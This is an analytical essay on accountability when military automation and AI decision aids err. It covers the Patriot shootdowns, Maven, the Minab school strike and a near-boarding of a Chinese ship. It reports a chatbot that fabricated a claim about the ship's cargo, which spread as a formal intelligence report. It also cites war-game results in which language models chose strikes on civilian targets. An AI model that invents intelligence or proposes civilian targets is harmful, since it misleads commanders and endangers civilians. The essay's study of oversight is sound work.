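In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending to its base, killing both people on board. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. They sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

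The British inquiry found several reasons for the mistake. Patriot's computer used very broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and its crew didn't know. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for another identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. In this case, more information sharing would probably have helped the Patriot crew override the display.

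Waiting would probably also have helped, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check a target before the system fired automatically. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes how this precaution failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

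An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

The official reviews put much of the blame on training and on how the Army had chosen to use automation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks. Iraq, however, fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a rare mistake was likely to hit a friendly aircraft. The board called for more operator control and for repairs to the identification equipment, which had performed badly in exercises for years.

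An Army board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard", according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. Hawley also reports that tests had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but that the warnings never reached operator training. According to a 2003 Army briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

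Patriot still had good reason to have an automatic mode, because defending against a ballistic missile involves too many fast steps for people to control each one. It engaged all nine missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and a probable ninth. But the Army was wrong to keep trusting the automation in crowded skies, where a radar contact was most likely to be a friendly aircraft.

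### From starting an action to watching one

In one of Patriot's two modes, the system waits for the operator's approval to fire. In the other, the operator monitors the system, which fires unless someone stops it. If the operator is distracted or unsure, the first mode will probably result in a missed target, but the second may kill a pilot.

Monitoring is also difficult. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the shootdowns, described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley points to evidence that people who only watch a system become slower to spot unusual events and lose practice at the skills they need to take over. The Army later taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley writes that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

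The April 2026 doctrine nevertheless expects people to monitor more actions that AI has started, and adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It does warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever automated tools they use, so a commander may have to answer for an action that nobody on the staff started.

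On 25 June 2026, the day Bloomberg revealed the new doctrine, the Pentagon announced an AI system called Agent Network. Its agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners in the project, which builds on the Palantir software underlying Maven. The Department of War says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and keeps commanders "in charge of every decision".

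According to the department, the agents are a decision aid and a human still starts each strike. But the agents start the search and choose which findings to turn into options. A commander can reject a bad option but can hardly object to the omission of a good one. If the commands use the same agents, they may all miss the same thing.

With the hours Agent Network saves, commanders could give people more time to check its options, or they could strike more targets. The announcement promises rigorous testing and oversight, but doesn't set a minimum review time or explain how a commander can see the evidence behind an option.

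### Should control lie mainly in the design?

Some critics of last-minute override would rather settle most questions before anyone uses the system. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, makes this case in writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Any white van soldiers see could be carrying explosives or a family. Soldiers who attack more readily will kill more civilians, but if they hold back, they will miss more attackers. Santoro thinks leaders should set this balance in advance, through doctrine and system design, because operators under stress will set it inconsistently.

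He also doubts that operators have any knowledge the system lacks. If they can describe the clues that make a van suspicious, engineers could in principle build those clues into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, he sees no reason to expect that a tired person with seconds to decide would do better.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, so the Pentagon should require certification before it awards a contract. Certification would force developers to disclose weaknesses while they could still fix them. For Maven, though, one certificate would not be enough, because its models and data feeds keep changing after the contract is signed.

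The Patriot cases support much of this argument. Better criteria in the computer would have protected the Tornado far more reliably than asking a crew to spot the mistake in a minute. But Santoro's reasoning is too quick on one point. The crew only had to wait, not classify the aircraft better than the computer did, because the computer would probably have corrected itself. A person who can't tell what a target is can still decide that it is safe to delay, if they know enough about the danger of waiting.

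Designers and testers also fail to foresee some problems. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. The standby rule, meant to prevent another accident, then contributed to one within days. AI may make such surprises more common. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September 2026 hearing that small changes in a statistical AI system's inputs can produce very different results. No test programme can try every input, so somebody still needs the power to stop the system when it receives one that the testers missed.

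At the same hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, offered a way to combine the two approaches. She said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She wants testers to check whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure, and whether investigators can trace its decisions afterwards. The Pentagon would then have to demonstrate an override before fielding a system.

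Santoro himself would keep people watching for signs that a whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the kinds of targets it proposes. For a shared system, this is probably more useful than asking each operator to catch every error. The Senate committee's proposed central record of failures would help them. But they would also need the power to withdraw the model quickly, and requiring several agencies to agree first could delay the withdrawal until it is too late.

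Stopping a system can also leave people undefended. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This prevented more friendly fire, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view it took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

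## Within one country, who answers when a shared output is wrong?

The commander who approves an operation is usually the easiest person to hold responsible for a mistake in it. But if the mistake began in another agency, the commander may have been unable to see it, and the people who could may not have been involved in the decision. Both problems arose in the 2026 war with Iran. In one case, officials discovered a false report shortly before an armed boarding, and in the other, American missiles hit a school.

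### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence came from another headquarters, Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to a CNN investigation summarised by The Indian Express, the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

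Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it and halted the operation. Ynet adds that CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The story depends on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii headquarters commented.

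CNN also could not establish which chatbot the analyst used, or whether it was a commercial or government product. So although the report was certainly shared, the chatbot itself may not have been. The format probably caused much of the harm, because recipients saw an ordinary intelligence report rather than a chatbot's answer.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account of how it became a target is a Bloomberg investigation, published as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Together with Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, it suggests this sequence:

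1. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's main target database, had classified the building as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. That had once been correct, but between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, and it became a school.
2. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the target database. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. Its replacement is years late.
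3. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, created coordinates from the DIA record, reportedly without checking it against current images.
4. The site went into Maven with other possible targets and emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
5. The site passed through the remaining reviews. None of the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists examined it. It is unclear whether Central Command requested "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target.

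The evidence about AI's role conflicts. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported former officials' view that human analysts and old target lists had caused the mistake. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites like this one. In September, officials from the Pentagon's internal investigation put more blame on how people used AI. They told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, although it was unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

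These accounts are compatible. The mistake began in a record that people maintained, and no public evidence shows that an AI model misidentified the school. But staff who believed that Maven would catch old data had less reason to look for it themselves, which is a form of automation bias. Maven could not have flagged the 2019 note for them unless somebody had connected Maven to the tool that held the note.

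Reported death tolls also vary. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 died. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) gives at least 175. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said in March that nobody outside the Iranian regime had confirmed its figures. The US government had not confirmed a toll either.

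Defense Secretary Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would investigate the Iran school strike. A preliminary inquiry reportedly found that US forces were probably responsible. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials said the main investigation had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not published it and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. News outlets had reported no release by early December.

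### Who might answer, and for what

Responsibility can take several forms. People may commit a crime, or be liable as commanders for crimes their subordinates commit. They may fail in their duty to take feasible precautions before an attack, or face discipline for neglecting their work. An institution may be at fault even if no individual is, and a supplier may owe compensation for a defective product. The table shows the most plausible form of responsibility for each role.

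| Role | Chinese ship | Minab school |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Special Operations Command Pacific: probably none, if its intelligence was accurate | DIA: institutional, for the outdated record; discipline only if somebody neglected a specific duty |
| Model maintainer | Unknown: probably none, since the error caused no known injury | Palantir, for Maven's software: possible supplier liability, but its contract and legal defences may protect it |
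| Analyst | The chatbot's user: discipline for circulating a claim without checking it | The 2019 analyst: hard to blame for recording the change. Central Command's targeting staff: discipline for not checking |
| Approving commander | Whoever ordered preparations for the boarding: little, since officials stopped it | Whoever approved the target: failure to take precautions, and perhaps discipline |
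| Program office | Unknown: institutional, if it supplied the chatbot without rules for checking its answers | NGA: institutional, if it let users think Maven would flag old data |

NGA appears in the last row because the strike came before the Pentagon moved Maven's program office.

### Crimes and the state of mind they require

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilian objects. The United States is not a party but accepts much of the statute as customary law. Just Security argues that a strike based on an outdated database entry falls well short of this crime if nobody involved knew that the building was a school. The American war crimes statute probably doesn't cover such a strike either, because it excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

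Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, thinks a prosecutor could get further. She accepts that failing to verify a target is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence that the attackers consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians. A UN fact-finding mission took a similar view in September, saying that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

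The disagreement is largely about recklessness, meaning that a person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge. Even if recklessness is enough, there is little public evidence of it. Recent images show what the planners would have seen if they had looked, but not that anyone suspected a problem and decided to go ahead. The mission also applied a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would, and its finding against a country doesn't identify a guilty person.

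People in the other roles are even less likely to be criminally liable. Nobody has suggested that DIA staff, NGA officials or Palantir's engineers knew about a plan to attack a school, and people who help with a crime are normally guilty only if they know what they are helping with. In the ship case there was no attack. If the boarding had gone ahead and led to deaths, people who honestly believed the report would probably have had a good defence.

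Command responsibility doesn't solve this problem. The Rome Statute's test for military commanders is whether they "should have known" of a violation. This is easier to prove than the test Just Security describes, knowledge of a violation or conscious disregard of clear information about it, which applies to civilian superiors. But a commander is liable only for a subordinate's crime, and if nobody on the staff had the necessary intent, there was no crime. DIA employees also aren't the Central Command commander's subordinates, so the doctrine is poorly suited to a commander who trusted another agency's record.

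### What planners had to check

The duty to take feasible precautions is the strongest legal basis for criticising the Minab strike. It doesn't require proof that anyone wanted to hit a school. The site was fixed, current images were available without a spy satellite, and the school had its own website. Just Security therefore finds it difficult to see how planners who used a record years out of date had done everything feasible to verify the target.

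The American position is that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military is enough. But an honest belief may be unreasonable if nobody did the checks. Lawfare argues that calling the strike a mistake does not remove responsibility for it.

Bo adds that planners can choose which datasets a decision aid uses, and that these systems can flag old data. If so, failing to set Maven up properly could itself break the duty, and the staff's expectation of a warning would be less strange. But Palantir upgraded Maven only after the strike, so the software may not have been able to give the warning they needed.

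The duty falls on those who plan or decide on an attack. That includes the approving commander and Central Command's targeting officers, but probably not a program office, a software company, or a database manager who never chose what to bomb. The country answers for a breach under the law of state responsibility, but a breach is not automatically a crime by any individual. The duty did not apply in the ship case, because a boarding is not necessarily an attack.

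Iran also had a duty, as all countries do, to keep civilians away from military sites as far as feasible. In its introduction to Boothby (2026), *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, the law-of-war blog Lawfire raises the question of why Iran would place a school beside a military facility. But a breach by Iran would not release the United States from its own duty to check.

Planners must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Just Security describes three missiles in rapid succession, the second of which hit the prayer room where the principal had gathered pupils after the first. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg counted two missiles, and a Fox News photo caption mentions reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart. Somebody might have been able to override the rest of the attack in 40 minutes, but may not have had the chance if the missiles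 were already on their way.

### Discipline inside the armed forces

A court-martial can punish neglect without proof of intent to harm civilians. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors must show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. Just Security describes this charge as more realistic for Minab than a war crimes charge. Commanders can also use administrative measures, such as a reprimand or removal from a post, which usually require less proof.

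It is hard to identify a duty that belonged to a particular person. The 2019 analyst wrote down what had changed, so the charge fits that analyst poorly. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. If updating it was one reviewer's job, there may be a case against that person. But if nobody was responsible for connecting the two systems, no individual neglected a duty in the worst failure. Article 92 also applies only to service members, according to Just Security, so civilian DIA employees would face workplace discipline instead.

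Discipline is easier to justify in the case of the Chinese ship, because one analyst asked the chatbot and sent out the answer. US intelligence rules already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, whatever tool they use. But officials told CNN that the military has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is not known which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst realised the chatbot was wrong. An analyst who followed local practice might fairly ask why no one had required a check.

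Staff at the agency that supplied the bad information can face discipline, as they did after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had proposed the target but gave the wrong address for it, and military databases failed to reveal the mistake. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The CIA's own leadership had to do this because the commander of the air campaign had no power to discipline CIA staff.

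### Institutions and suppliers

An institution can be at fault even if every employee followed instructions. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported weaknesses in the DIA's target database. The administration then ordered a very large opening attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. According to the Los Angeles Times, Maven had condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes. Neither the 2019 analyst nor a targeting officer made these decisions about money, staff and speed.

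A program office makes a similar decision when it chooses a model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These were commercial models in a war game, and both are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about today's Maven. But if models differ this much, an office that picks one without testing for such differences shares responsibility for the results.

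Institutions are much easier to criticise than to hold legally responsible. American law bars most lawsuits against the government over combat or over injuries that happen abroad. Congress can question officials and change their budgets, and the Pentagon can pay victims voluntarily, but none of this gives a family in Minab a right to compensation.

A claim against Palantir would meet different obstacles. People familiar with its contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of data in Maven, though users often form expectations that differ from a contract's terms. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* also gives military suppliers a defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about.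 The third condition could matter if Palantir knew that staff were counting on a warning Maven could not give, but no public evidence shows that the company knew this.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If the machine changes through learning, its makers and users may be unable to do either, so it seems unfair to blame them, and it makes no sense to blame the machine. Drinkall describes a related worry that when people and AI decision aids act together, it becomes unclear who is responsible.

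Neither wartime case fits Matthias's argument well. An old database entry put the Minab school on the target list, and a current photograph would have exposed the mistake. In the ship case, nobody could have predicted the specific false claim, but chatbots are known to make things up sometimes, so the analyst could have foreseen that kind of error and checked for it.

Both cases look more like what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. So many people contribute to an organisation's decision that no single contribution seems to deserve the blame. Sharing a system makes this worse, because the contributors belong to agencies that may have no common superior below the Secretary of Defense. Better AI might not help, because the problem comes from how organisations divide the work.

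Military officers often reply that there is no gap, because the approving commander is always responsible. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a panel in March that a commander "will ultimately be held responsible", rather than a machine or a software engineer, Air Force Times reported. This rule helps because everyone knows before a strike who will have to explain it, and that person has a strong reason to ask questions. Without the rule, each agency could blame the one before it.

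But it looks too confident as a prediction. Months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not publicly named anyone as responsible. Prospect had argued that no individual was likely to take the blame, even if the United States should have known the site was a school.

### Is it fair to blame the commander?

It is fair to require commanders to explain a decision based on a wrong output and help repair the harm, even if another agency misled them, because they chose to use force. They should be punished only if they were also at fault, because a commander who made every reasonable check and was still deceived has done nothing that punishment could correct.

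Whoever approved the Minab target probably could not see the 2019 note or search the DIA's separate systems, but that is a weaker excuse than it first appears. Even without that access, they could have required a recent image of every fixed target near homes or schools, or asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

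The number of targets is a better excuse, because no commander can personally study 1,000 sites without relying on a staff and a process. If their superiors demanded the pace and removed some of the reviewers, those superiors should answer for the greater risk of error. The commander still had to speak up if the pace made proper checks impossible. It is not public whether anyone at Central Command did so.

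The commanders in the ship case had less chance to notice the error, because the report apparently gave them no sign that a chatbot had supplied its central claim. The officials who looked closer deserve credit, but it would have been unfair to expect every recipient to investigate how an ordinary-looking report was written. Requiring the analyst to label the AI's contribution and attach the evidence for it would be much easier.

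A rule that blames only the commander also gives other agencies little reason to improve. The DIA could leave its systems unconnected and let Central Command take the consequences. If everyone who used bad data were excused, commanders would have a reason not to check it carefully. It would be better for commanders to answer for their decision to rely on the data, and for the data's owner to answer for anything it knew and failed to pass on.

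### What the inspector general found

The Pentagon had been building an organisation to catch mistakes like the one in Minab. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. The plan called for preventing target misidentification, hiring specialists and building a common database of incidents. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reviewed the plan in a report dated 13 May.

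By February 2025, the department had at least partly completed all 11 objectives. That month, two senior officials proposed major cuts. Hegseth had announced no decision on their proposals by April 2026, but much of the department acted as though he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the Army stopped paying for the database. The department missed the deadline on every objective.

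Two of the detailed findings directly concern shared systems. First, the Joint Staff had not standardised how much confidence in the intelligence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified. Two commands could therefore see the same detection in Maven and apply different standards to it. The Joint Staff objected that the plan had required only common terminology. Second, the Joint Staff had set no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a common list of questions to answer or sources to consult. That makes it harder to compare mistakes across commands and notice a shared cause.

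The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. The Inspector General recommended a plan to ensure compliance with the law, but the Under Secretary for Policy, Elbridge Colby, said the plan was unnecessary. The Inspector General also recommended that the Joint Staff give commands sample guidance and training based on past incidents. Both of the report's recommendations remained unresolved.

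The former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash". On the day it came out, The Intercept noted, the commander of the Iran war told Congress that the military could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The cancelled database might have helped, but restoring its funding would not have provided a working system at once, because testers had found it unusable, according to the inspector general's appendix.

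The inspector general finished collecting evidence in September 2025, before the war, and did not examine the Minab strike. Officials told Bloomberg that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that planners had drawn up the campaign without the civilian-harm specialists. Reviews by such teams were routine in recent years but not mandatory. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake, but it would at least have given someone the job of asking who used the building.

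### The records an investigator would need

Amnesty International UK says that investigators should examine how the military may have used AI in gathering intelligence, choosing targets and taking precautions. They can do that only if each agency kept records that can be combined with the others'. The table shows what investigators could establish from such records.

| Record | What it could settle about the ship | What it could settle about the school |
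|---|---|---|
| The source record's history, with image dates and analysts' notes | What the Hawaii headquarters actually reported | Why the 2019 note never reached the target database |
| The prompt, model version, settings and full output | Whether the chatbot invented the claim or the analyst misread it | Whether AI ranked or summarised the site, and from what data |
| What each user saw | Whether readers could tell that AI had helped | Whether Maven displayed the record's age |
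| Checks and objections, with times | Who first doubted the report, and what prompted them | Whether anyone asked for vetting, and how long reviewers had |
| Approvals and the orders behind them | Who started preparations for the boarding | Who accepted the target, and who set the pace |
| Recipients and later corrections | Whether everyone who received the report learned that it was false | Whether other targets came from equally old records |

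The records would need a common reference number for each target or report, so that an investigator could follow it from one agency's system to the next. Someone would also need the authority to collect all the records. Central Command can order its own staff to hand over records, but it does not command the DIA. Central Command also carried out the strike, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the investigation, so appointing a general from elsewhere only partly answers doubts about independence.

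Where the AI ran affects who can provide its records. If the analyst used a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it may have a record of the conversation. If the model ran on classified government servers, the supplier may not have access to the prompts, so the government has to keep the log itself.

Bo suggests tamper-resistant logs, including ones that use blockchain technology. Such a log could show that nobody altered an approval after the strike, but not that the approver had looked at the evidence, and it would omit doubts raised only in conversation. Joseph Chapa, the military ethicist, warned at the September hearing that complex AI systems can be hard to audit, because even a complete record of inputs and outputs may not reveal why the model produced a particular answer.

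The Pentagon has to report civilian casualties to Congress each year but doesn't have to say whether AI contributed to an incident. Military Times reports that Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding this to the annual report. A yes or no answer would be of limited use for Minab, where officials still disagree about what counts as AI's contribution. Congress would learn more if the Pentagon had to name the system, the data it used and the people who checked its output.

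## Have single accountable commanders worked in other shared military systems?

Single accountable commanders have a mixed record in military systems that several organisations share. American forces have run large air campaigns under one air commander since 1991, and after a fatal crash in 2006, Britain made named officers personally answerable for the safety of military aircraft. But in 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters from the same task force. And the general who leads US nuclear command and control depends on the armed services to buy most of the equipment.

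### The arguments for and against one role

Officers who favour a single role usually cite unity of command, the principle that forces with one objective should answer to one commander. If two headquarters disagree about whether Maven's detections are safe to use, a common superior can decide in minutes, whereas without one the headquarters may have to negotiate. A single role also makes it harder for agencies to blame one another after a mistake like the one in Minab.

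Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that AI should fit the way armed forces already assign responsibility. Many contributors to the debate about military AI call for "meaningful human control", which in their view assumes a person closely supervising a machine that can do little by itself. As machines do more, the person's job becomes less like control and more like command. They draw on Australian military doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. Under "mission command", the philosophy adopted by NATO and many Western forces, the commander states the aim, sets the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to work out how to proceed. A general remains accountable for the operation without being expected to watch every soldier.

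This has the advantage that officers already understand it. But mission command depends on trust, and Australian doctrine ties trust to competence in the task at hand. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, and for several they answer "Yes and No", depending on the context. Sharing a system adds a further difficulty, because a subordinate normally has one commander, who can retrain or replace them, while an image model in Maven serves many commanders at once, none of whom can retrain it.

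The same Australian doctrine defines control more narrowly than command, and that definition may fit better. A commander can have control over "other organisations not normally under their command", but only over part of what those organisations do. An officer with this kind of control over Maven could order NGA to withdraw a model without having command of NGA.

The main objection to a single role is that the officer who holds it may have to answer for a model without being able to see its error rates or order a change. The officer would then be answering for other people's work and would be a convenient scapegoat, because the institution could dismiss one person without fixing the fault. Giving the officer real power creates a different problem, because requests would pile up if every command had to ask the same person before switching off a function.

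### One commander for the air

During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force and Navy divided North Vietnam into zones and largely ran separate air campaigns in them. For the 1991 Gulf War, the American theatre commander put one officer, Air Force Lieutenant General Charles Horner, in charge of air operations as joint force air component commander. Horner's staff planned the attacks and issued a daily schedule, the air tasking order, which set where and when aircraft from several services and countries would fly.

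The air component commander often also serves as area air defence commander, as Horner did. The area air defence commander writes the plan for defending the airspace, sets the procedures for identifying aircraft, and decides how freely fighters and missile batteries may fire. Units from every service must follow these rules, although they keep the right to defend themselves.

Neither commander owns the forces, which the services still train, equip and pay for. In 1991 the Marine Corps kept many of its aircraft to support its own troops, and allied governments could refuse missions. The schedule was also too long for the Navy's carriers to receive electronically, so aircraft had to deliver copies to them.

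Coalition fighters didn't shoot down any friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. This is encouraging but weak evidence that a single commander works, because most of the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground or fled, which made identification easier. The coalition also had an area air defence commander in 2003, but Patriot batteries still shot down friendly aircraft. Those shootdowns had much to do with software, equipment and training that the commander did not control.

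An equivalent commander for Maven could order every headquarters to stop acting on one kind of detection. That would protect people quickly, but someone else would still have to correct the model.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, American, British, French and Turkish aircraft in a task force called Operation Provide Comfort kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by Congress's audit agency, the task force's commander had operational control of its US Army and Air Force units and more limited tactical control of the allied ones. Below him, an air component directed the fighters and the AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracked and guided the others. The air component also had tactical control of the Army's Black Hawk helicopters, so on paper one chain of command covered every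 aircraft.

The air component's commander also commanded two Air Force wings. His director of operations ran the daily flying and, according to the task force commander, was really acting as the air component commander. For decisions that couldn't wait, the director relied on a mission director on the ground and on the airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS. Under the rules, that officer's directions were final, and pilots had to report to the officer whenever they intercepted an unidentified aircraft.

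On 14 April 1994, two Black Hawks were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser across the zone. The AWACS crew knew about the helicopters, but the pilots of two F-15 fighters did not, partly because the daily schedule listed helicopter flights "as required" instead of giving times. The pilots twice told the AWACS crew about unknown radar contacts, and nobody replied that Army helicopters were in the area. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency and heard none of this.

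Each F-15 passed the helicopters once, for a few seconds, and its pilot was unlikely to see their markings at that speed and distance. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters, a Soviet design. He and his wingman each fired one missile, killing all 26 people on board.

The airborne command officer had the authority to stop the engagement and knew the pilots were intercepting something. He later testified that he had been thinking about a possible Iraqi trap and had no idea they would fire so quickly. The pilots didn't contact him before firing, although the helicopters posed no threat to them. According to the mission director, the helicopters were so slow that the fighters could have gone back to Turkey, refuelled and still caught them before they left the zone.

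About a week earlier, another officer in the same post had used this authority to order F-15s to break off an intercept. Their pilots ignored him at first, and that evening several F-15 pilots asked whether he was a "combat player". The director of operations supported him and told the F-15 detachment's representative that the officer's word was final. Yet a former air component commander, who had left days before the shootdown, told the accident board that the airborne command element "had no decision-making authority". The board repeated this as fact, despite contrary testimony from people who knew the operation better.

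The person with the authority to stop the attack was therefore in roughly the right place, but he didn't know how little time he had, and the F-15 pilots had recently resisted that same authority. His rank may also have mattered. GAO notes that in wartime a colonel or general held the post and managed the air battle, while in Provide Comfort a major or lieutenant colonel held it and mostly reacted to events.

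The task force commander also did not control staffing. He had noticed a problem with supervision of the F-15 detachment and repeatedly asked for an experienced F-15 pilot to join his staff. A general in a different chain of command controlled those posts. He said that no pilot could be spared, and the task force did not get one until after the shootdown.

Military investigators examined the conduct of 14 officers. A court-martial tried only one, a captain who supervised the AWACS controllers, and acquitted him. Most of the others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and the task force commander also lost his command. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff found that the files of seven officers didn't properly reflect their failures. He added letters to those files and barred five of the officers from flying or controlling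 aircraft for at least three years. GAO did not judge whether the punishments were fair. An Air Force official who knew the investigation well counted over 130 separate mistakes, so it's hard to see how punishing any one person could have been adequate.

Most of the corrections dealt with information. The task force put the helicopters' flight times in the daily schedule, gave their crews radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. It also made one colonel the full-time commander of the air component, with no wings to run as well. The military evidently thought the single role was sound but its holder had been too busy with other jobs to fill it.

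### Nimrod and the duty holders

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. The RAF's inquiry found that leaking fuel had met a hot pipe.

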